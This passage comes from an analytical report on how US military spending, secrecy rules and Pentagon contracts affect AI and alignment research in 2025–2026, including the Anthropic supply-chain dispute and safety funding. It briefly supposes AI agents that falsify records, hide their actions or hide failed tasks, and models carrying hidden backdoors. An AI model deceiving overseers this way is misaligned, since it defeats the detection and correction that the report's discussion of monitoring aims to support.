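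A clearance requirement would be more restrictive than the voluntary review of the 1980s. AI companies employ many foreigners, who generally cannot get clearances. One of the Reuters sources said some cryptographers might lose access to their own research.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results, because of its strong interest in encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, considered disclosure and research separately, though the pause had combined them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported careful disclosure when a discovery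 threatens systems in use, but opposed slowing the research itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and an adversary can keep trying while American researchers wait. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

Her distinction is persuasive. Withholding an attack for a few months gives banks and governments time to change their systems, but stopping the search for attacks does not protect them against weaknesses that someone else finds first. The best argument for a pause is that the results may be easier to steal than to keep secret, in which case each new discovery adds to the danger. Whether they are depends on the companies' security, which outsiders cannot judge.

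Rearmament did not cause this dispute. The NSA would have wanted to control these discoveries, which came from commercial AI models, even if its budget had been flat. Military secrecy can therefore now affect AI research that receives no military funding, so counting defense contracts would understate the effect of secrecy.

### When secrecy is worth its cost

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it can delay dangerous uses of knowledge. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, concluded that graphite would not work and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German program, which also had far less money than the American one. But publishing the measurements could have helped Germany,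 and withholding them did the public almost no harm at the time.

Stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

How long a secret lasts depends on how many other people are close to discovering it. IBM's researchers knew in 1974 about a powerful method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. University researchers did not publish it until about 1990, so the NSA gained some 16 years. The main ideas of public-key cryptography stayed secret for less time. British government mathematicians worked them out between 1970 and 1974, but American academics, who had to repeat the work, published them independently from 1976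 on. The British government kept its own work secret until 1997, long after the secret had lost its value.

In the 2026 case, two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others could do so soon. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI models in general, so the gap in cryptography could differ. If the estimates are roughly right, a long pause would use up most of the lead it was meant to protect.

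Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work. IBM designed the US government's standard cipher of the 1970s to resist differential cryptanalysis, but it could not explain the design without revealing the attack. Many cryptographers suspected for years that the NSA had built in a hidden weakness, and they had no good way to learn that the design was sound against differential cryptanalysis.

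Secrecy probably harms alignment research most by preventing outside researchers from checking results. Suppose a military laboratory develops a test that appears to catch AI agents that falsify records. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for an adversary to train an agent to pass it. But outside researchers can't look for kinds of falsification the test misses, so the laboratory may trust an agent it shouldn't. Secrecy is easier to justify for a specific recipe, such as instructions that make a widely used agent hide its actions, because the agent's developer can fix it before anyone publishes the details.

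A deadline would keep such a delay from becoming permanent. During the Second World War, any one of the reviewing agencies could impose a secrecy order, but all of them had to agree to lift it early, and officials were usually cautious. Annual renewal under the 1951 law only partly solved this problem. The orders that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied lasted about four years on average. The longest lasted 23 years, and most AI methods would be obsolete well before then.

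## Surveys and employment data on AI researchers and military work

The secrecy rules in military contracts bind only the people who agree to do the work, so the number of researchers a larger budget would restrict depends on how many accept it. The two main surveys of AI specialists' views on military work date from 2019 and 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before several frontier labs began selling AI to the Pentagon, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

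### AI professionals in 2020

Between March and May 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked for companies in six American metropolitan areas. Only 160 (4%) responded. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported that 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

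Each respondent read one of five descriptions of a contract their employer might bid for, and said whether they would be willing to work on it. The answers depended heavily on the project.

| Project | People asked | Willing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| Predicting extreme weather for disaster relief worldwide, with allies | 26 | 81% |
| Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers in combat | 19 | 42% |
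| All five projects | 118 | 64% |

The 42% figure for the combat headsets represents eight people, and with a group that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The gap between disaster relief and battlefield projects as a whole was unlikely to be due to chance.

A majority also said they would be more willing if the money funded only basic research, but the growth in the 2027 request is in later-stage work.

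The most common objection was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the results. Respondents also often mentioned paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing. Clearance rules mattered more to people who liked the idea of Pentagon work than to the 17 who opposed it, only one of whom chose them as a drawback. Relaxing those rules might therefore attract people who already like the idea, but would probably win over few of the others.

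Only 17% of respondents always knew who was funding their projects, and 31% knew more than half of the time. A defense contract could therefore change what some engineers work on without their deciding to do military research.

The low response rate could have distorted all these results. Suppose only 1,000 of the 4,000 people felt positive about Pentagon work, but 6% of them replied, compared with 3.3% of the others. The survey would have received 60 positive replies and about 100 others, so it would have shown 38% support when the true figure was 25%. Aiken and colleagues found that the respondents resembled the larger group in location, employer size and type of work. They also found that leaving national defense out of the invitation made no clear difference to the response rate. Both findings make a large bias less likely, but the views of the people who didn't reply are still unknown.

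### Machine learning researchers and later surveys

Academic researchers were more hostile to weapons work. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people from around the world who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They received 524 replies in autumn 2019, a response rate of 17%. 58% of respondents strongly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

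Researchers in the United States gave the US military an average trust score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 from the American public. Secrecy would also have conflicted with many researchers' expectations of their colleagues, since 84% thought that authors must always share at least a general description of their methods.

The two surveys are compatible. Aiken and colleagues asked company employees about Pentagon projects in general, many of which are unrelated to weapons. Zhang and colleagues asked about particular uses, and their respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities.

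A RAND survey of 1,178 software engineers, which ended in April 2021, found similar reservations. At least a third of the respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to Executive Gov (2022). CSET later compared its own survey with another and concluded that most technology workers in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects, though their willingness depended on the project's purpose.

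Surveys on military AI from 2026 have covered groups other than AI researchers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals, who had already chosen that kind of career. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports the views of 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Neither shows whether an AI researcher would now accept a military job.

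### Staff protests since 2018

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Most of the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey approved of that decision, and only 9% opposed it. Microsoft employees also objected that year to their company's bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft bid anyway and won.

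Staff had less success in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models on classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported in March that nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter asking their companies to refuse the use of their AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Close to 600 Google employees then signed another letter opposing Google's own deal, and one researcher put the later total at about 1,000. Google signed the deal anyway. In Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), current and former employees said layoffs had weakened their bargaining position. One who had resigned over Maven said Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists staff once used to organize.

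Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics work at OpenAI, resigned over the company's military agreement. A Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop Google's military deal from inside the company and later explained his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Two of his colleagues, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had joined to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A company that signs a military contract can therefore lose researchers who have never worked on a military project.

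Other DeepMind employees in London are trying to form a union. In November two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the vote would cover 1,200 people and that the organizers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds. If they won that right, researchers could refuse to work on weapons without losing their jobs.

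A few technology executives have instead joined the military part-time. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. Their commissions are a sign of friendlier relations between the companies and the Pentagon, but they were each to serve only about 120 hours a year, which together amounts to about a quarter of one full-time job.

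### What petitions can show

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the start of 2026. Signers of the Maven petition therefore made up nearly 4% of its staff, and signers of the 2026 letter about 0.5%. Because a petition records only people who agree with it and choose to sign, the lower share doesn't show that opposition fell by the same proportion, or that employees who didn't sign the 2026 letter supported the Pentagon deal.

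Some employees had not heard of the 2026 letter because Google had said little about the deal. Liguori told the BBC that others feared retaliation and that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google replied that it had channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. The organizers of the joint Google and OpenAI letter verified signatures but let people sign anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget reported that only about half of the early signers gave their names.

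Petitions also miss people with mixed feelings, who might not count as either supporters or opponents. An OpenAI researcher wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that he would rather OpenAI did not work on weapons or spying, but he saw the Pentagon agreement as a chance to develop better safeguards.

A vote among people who have already joined a campaign has the same weakness. In May the Communication Workers Union announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid for recognition. Nolan noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) that there had been no vote among the staff as a whole.

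Resignations are better evidence of strong feeling because the person gives up a job. Among Zhang and colleagues' respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Only a tiny fraction of the labs' researchers are known to have resigned in 2026. The two figures are not quite comparable, because threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and licensing a general-purpose model to the Pentagon is not the same as building a weapon. Even so, using the 31% as a forecast of departures would probably produce far too high an estimate.

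Companies can also replace the people who leave. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who joined for the company's original mission might leave, but that people early in their careers could fill their posts. The lab would then have as many researchers as before, but fewer who objected to military work. Alignment research could lose more than is visible in the head count if the people who worry most about misuse of AI are also the most likely to resign.

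### Investment, headcount and pay

Investors put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2024, according to PitchBook figures in Fortune (2026).

Estimates of how much defense tech companies raised in 2025 differ by a factor of five because data companies disagree about what counts as defense. *2025 Was a Breakout Year for Defense Tech Startups* cites a PitchBook figure of $49.1 billion, which includes companies that also sell to civilians. S&P counted $29 billion, according to Struta (2026), and Crunchbase counted $9.6 billion, according to The Washington Times (2026). All three show strong growth, but companies may spend the money on things other than AI, such as shipyards.

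Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, had just over 3,500 employees in September 2024, 46% more than in December 2023, according to Fortune (2024). By April 2026 it had more than 6,200, according to Kenaley (2026), in *Defense Tech Hiring Boom 2026*. The company was opening a factory during this period, so many of the new employees probably work in manufacturing rather than AI research. Kenaley also wrote that defense companies were drawing machine learning researchers away from commercial technology. As a recruiter, he is well placed to notice such moves, but he also benefits if employers believe competition for talent is strong.

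The government can rarely outbid private employers for AI researchers. Ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000, while an experienced researcher at a frontier lab can earn several times that, including shares. Defense startups can also offer shares, which have become easier to turn into cash. Investors' exits from such companies, mostly through acquisitions, rose from $18.2 billion in 2024 to $54.4 billion in 2025, according to Defense News (2026). Higher defense spending is therefore more likely to raise researchers' pay through contractors than through government jobs.

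### Measuring moves between employers

CSET's *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* comes closer to measuring how people move. Motivated by the defense sector's shortage of technical workers, it used LinkedIn job histories from the data company Revelio Labs to follow these workers between industries and cities. But AI researchers are only a small part of the technical workforce. The study also dates from a period of layoffs at large technology companies, before the latest growth in defense startups, so it can't show how many AI researchers military employers have hired since.

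A stronger test would track people who had published at machine learning conferences and compare how many joined military employers before and after a rise in spending. Their publications would also show whether they had worked on alignment. The test would still miss some moves, since people in secret programs may describe their jobs vaguely or not at all.

Job histories would also not show people who start contributing to military AI without changing employer, which may be the most common change. When Google licenses its Gemini models for use on classified networks, an engineer who improves Gemini contributes to military AI. If her manager moves her from testing for deception to adapting the model for the Pentagon, she stops working on alignment research, but her LinkedIn page still lists Google as her employer.

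### Citizenship and clearances

Classified programs can hire from only part of the field because security clearances generally go only to US citizens. An employer or agency also has to sponsor each application. Jobs outside research can require a clearance too. For a *Staff Analytics Engineer* job managing company data, Anduril asks for someone eligible for a Secret clearance. A Top Secret clearance, the next level up, typically took about eight months in 2024 and 2025.

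In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 81% of those who gave their citizenship were American. The share is much lower among new researchers. Students on temporary visas earned nearly 60% of American computer science doctorates around 2020, according to National Science Foundation data. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since some of those educated abroad have become Americans. But permanent residents usually have to wait five years to apply, so the pool of eligible people grows slowly.

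The effect on pay could be large. Suppose 600 of 1,000 researchers are citizens and half of those would accept classified work, which leaves 300 potential hires. Filling 100 jobs would then take a third of this group, though only 10% of the field. In the earlier wage model with slow supply, pay for the group would rise by 33%, compared with 10% if the program could recruit from the whole field.

The actual increase would probably be smaller, because civilian employers can replace a departing American with a foreign researcher and so have less reason to match the offer. If this made civilian demand for citizens three times as responsive to pay, the increase would be about 13%. Researchers who already hold clearances could get higher pay, since hiring them avoids months of waiting.

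An open alignment group with many foreign researchers would therefore lose fewer people to classified programs than a group made up of citizens. It would be less protected against losing them to unclassified military work. Arms export rules often keep weapons data from foreigners, but they treat permanent residents much like citizens. A company that adapts an ordinary AI model for office work at the Pentagon may be able to use its other foreign staff too.

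## AI companies' military contracts and use policies

Frontier labs set the terms for military use of their models through contracts and usage policies, the rules that customers agree to follow. OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their rules on military use between January 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic also loosened its rules but kept two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed. The lawsuits that followed made much of the negotiation public.

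### How the policies changed

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but still prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons or harm people. That November Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its downloadable Llama models. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after the staff protests over Project Maven. Google cited the global competition for leadership in AI as one reason for the change.

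The current growth in American defense spending probably did not cause these three changes, which all came before the July 2025 reconciliation law and before the Pentagon asked labs to drop their restrictions. The companies may have expected more military business, but they also had better models to sell and competitors who wanted the same customers.

### Contracts and classified systems

By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was for two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

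By then, Anthropic was well established in classified work. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its standing in this work had reversed by the end of 2026.

| Company | Terms for military use | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful uses, with three stated limits | Agreement for classified networks since February 2026 |
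| Google | Any lawful use | Gemini licensed for classified networks |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Any lawful use | Agreement for classified networks since February 2026 |
| Meta | Exception for US national security | Agencies and contractors can run Llama themselves |
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Excluded from Pentagon systems and defense work |

Unclassified use has also grown. GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to the government technology site Nextgov.

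In September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to follow within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A lab that competitors can replace in about six months has limited power to set conditions by itself.

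### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Customers agreed to these limits by contract, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

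In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not been written to address what AI made possible.

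On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of defense work. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

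Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects. He signed the formal designations on March 3. Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, had written the memo justifying the label. On the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here."

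### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. It accepted all lawful uses but named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and involve its staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

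In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." The contract limited autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so a change in policy could weaken the limit. But OpenAI's approach had the advantage that a filter run by the developer can block a request, whereas Anthropic would have had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word. Outsiders cannot compare how well the two approaches would work, because the filters and their results on classified networks are secret.

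### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's opinion at length.

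| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | One designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's order to contractors | The other designation |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
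| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Allowed because of urgency, and harmless |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference between the rulings. Lin applied a law Congress wrote with hackers and hostile suppliers in mind, and she found no reason to think that a company arguing openly about its contract would turn to secret sabotage. The Washington judges applied a broader law from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this law does not require a bad motive and said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the narrower one.

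The courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. In his memo, Michael had partly blamed the growing risk on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin treated this as direct evidence of retaliation. Katsas agreed that the law protects Anthropic's statements about AI safety, but thought the Pentagon had acted because the company refused its terms. The courts may have differed partly because only Lin's case covered Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which reached far beyond military purchases and attacked the company's politics.

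The disagreement that matters most for alignment research was about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found that the company cannot change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before they use it. She saw no danger specific to Anthropic, because any AI supplier could hide something in a new version. The majority in Washington replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves.

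Training a model to refuse some requests is ordinary alignment work. If control over that training can make a supplier a security risk regardless of its intentions, a lab could protect itself by training fewer refusals into its military models. But Michael had also warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which alignment researchers try to detect, so the Pentagon has a reason to fund some of their work. The court records do not show that it did, and Lin noted that they contain no explanation of why the existing tests were not enough.

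### The case for each side

The Pentagon's argument concerns who should decide how the country fights. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepted that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but argued that it should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Unlike a president, Anthropic's management cannot be removed by voters. The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), also raised the practical concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. A commander using AI to coordinate defenses against a drone attack cannot stop to negotiate an exception with a supplier.

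Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from it. The company had repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, listed ordinary ways to end the relationship, including canceling contracts and telling particular contractors not to use Anthropic. The government's own actions also made the alleged danger hard to believe. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before he labeled Anthropic a risk, and agencies later worked with the company on Mythos, a new model for defending computer systems.

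The Pentagon has the better argument about its freedom to choose suppliers, which Lin did not dispute, but its argument for the label is weaker. The majority thought a complete break was reasonable because checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and costly. That could justify removing Claude from defense products, but not Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, which the government's own lawyers conceded had no legal basis.

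In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argued that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*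 (2026) that it would grant the request. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the government. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defense work.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

In June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to Constantin, it says suppliers must get government approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI model that the armed forces depend on. Agencies therefore need people who understand what an update does to decide which changes to allow.

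The rule addresses the Pentagon's fear of losing a model during an operation more directly than the supply chain label does. It matters most where the developer still runs the model, as OpenAI does in the cloud. The developer already has no access to a copy that the government runs on its own computers, and the planned government-owned data centers would make such copies more common.

The memorandum's effect on safety work depends on how quickly agencies respond. If a lab discovered that a model it runs for the Army had learned to hide failed tasks, it would normally retrain the model or add a filter at once. Under the memorandum, it would have to tell the Army and wait for permission, which could delay the fix. But the Army would then know about the problem, and the lab would have to show that the new version behaves better. That could increase demand for assurance, and perhaps for methods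 of detecting deception.

### Revenue and the power to exclude

Military contracts are tiny compared with the labs' other business. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million of Anthropic's contract evenly over two years, the $25 million a quarter would have been about 0.15% of that revenue. The share was larger when the company signed the contract, but still less than 2%.

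Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," at least ten times the most it could have earned from the contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the label. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic gave these figures while trying to show a court that it had been harmed. Its total revenue kept rising after the designation, by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so losing the Pentagon as a customer did not stop it from expanding. The growth does not show what the widest restrictions would have cost the company, because Lin's March order had blocked them by then.

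The government can also pressure a lab without a contract. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight, as Constantin reported. The cryptography pause was another example. The government's influence over the largest labs therefore comes mainly from its power to restrict their other business, which doesn't require a larger defense budget. But a small company that earns most of its income from the Pentagon could change its research for the revenue alone.

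Anthropic had not dropped its two restrictions by December 2026, despite the money and the threat. The effect on its competitors is harder to judge. The threat may have influenced Google, which accepted the Pentagon's terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But Google had already abandoned its promise on weapons a year earlier and might have signed anyway.

### Changes in staff, compute and safety policy

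The public records show changes in policies and contracts much more clearly than changes in research. OpenAI, Meta and Google rewrote their rules, and the Pentagon replaced a supplier. Anthropic trained separate Claude models for national security customers and put substantial resources into helping them secure critical software, free of charge. Some employees at other labs resigned. The records do not show how many researchers or chips, if any, labs moved from alignment to military work. Adapting a model for classified use takes people and computing time, so labs may have moved some, but they could also have hired new staff and bought more chips.

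On February 24, the day Amodei met with Hegseth, Anthropic published a new version of its main safety policy. The new version weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic no longer promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company probably didn't make this change to satisfy the Pentagon. It explained the change by pointing to competitors who had made no such promise, and it refused Hegseth's demands two days later.

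The dispute may also have made people at the labs more cautious about what they say in public. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Michael's memo cited public statements by Amodei and others at Anthropic as grounds for distrust, which gave the employees some reason for concern. But their warning is a prediction by people who opposed the designation. Confirming it would require evidence that a lab withheld safety findings because of the government's actions.

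Government pressure can also add safety work. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline.

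The accord is good evidence that the government can get even its opponent in court to accept new safety commitments. It is weaker evidence of growth in research. Several of these companies already had safety teams and could meet part of the commitment by reorganizing them. Auditors check whether a company follows its procedures, which is closer to assurance than to alignment research. The accord would add to open alignment research only if the auditors published their methods. The audit firms will also need people who understand AI models well enough to test them. While such people are scarce, the firms may hire some from groups that now do alignment research.

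## Who funds AI safety research and what gets published

Safety research can gain money while outsiders learn less about its results. Charitable funders expect to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, and defense agencies have begun to pay universities to study AI agents that pursue the wrong goals. Over the same period, the US government's AI safety center stopped publishing its research, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from an outside assessment of its work.

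### What philanthropists give

Philanthropy appears to be the largest source of money for safety research outside the frontier labs. The best current list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund updated on November 1. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information. The last column of the table shows where each 2026 figure comes from.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Source of the 2026 figure |
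|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 | Its budget for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate, from $130 million of grants under preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring material that it later removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A goal in a job posting |
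| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Various |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The 2026 total is too high as an estimate of spending on alignment research. More than half is Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, which also covers risks such as pandemics. By mid-October, Coefficient's public lists showed about $287 million in 2026 grants from its two main funds for AI work. The lists left out at least $240 million announced elsewhere, including $160 million for an organization called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an alignment group. Together, these grants total roughly $530 million, which is a safer figure than $1 billion.

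Many of the grants also pay for policy work, training courses and public debate. Coefficient counts $351 million of its 2025 commitments as technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field). Some money appears in two rows because funders give through one another, although Manifund thinks this makes little difference to the total.

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 funding, so its position was much like that of ARPA's computing office in 1960s AI research. The new funders reduce the field's dependence on one source, but several depend on the AI industry's success. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and by November it had not published a list of its safety grants. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity to avoid a financial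 interest in the policies it supports.

Philanthropists can also make decisions quickly. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants on a large scale in 2026, takes five days on average to decide on awards of up to $20,000. A researcher who dislikes the terms of a defense grant therefore has more alternatives than a computer scientist had in 1965 or 2005.

### Labs, governments and universities

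The frontier labs employ many alignment researchers and supply the compute for their experiments, but do not publish what they spend on either. Their promises are a poor guide to their spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on aligning very capable AI, but dissolved the team less than a year later.

Companies also pay for work elsewhere. The largest shared program is the Alignment Project, run by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. According to UK AISI, it started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, with 60 grants in its first round. The backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada, so not all of the money comes from governments. Canada's contribution is small. It pays for four projects at up to $165,000 a year each, according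 to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers five years of compute, which it valued at $250 million, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Unlike a cash grant, donated compute protects a university group from higher chip prices.

University researchers depend on all these sources and on the NSF, whose budget the White House wants to cut by more than half. Schmidt Sciences, one of the main philanthropic funders of academic safety research, gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. It closed three more calls for proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November, so some academic funding expected in 2026 may not arrive until 2027.

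### The number of researchers

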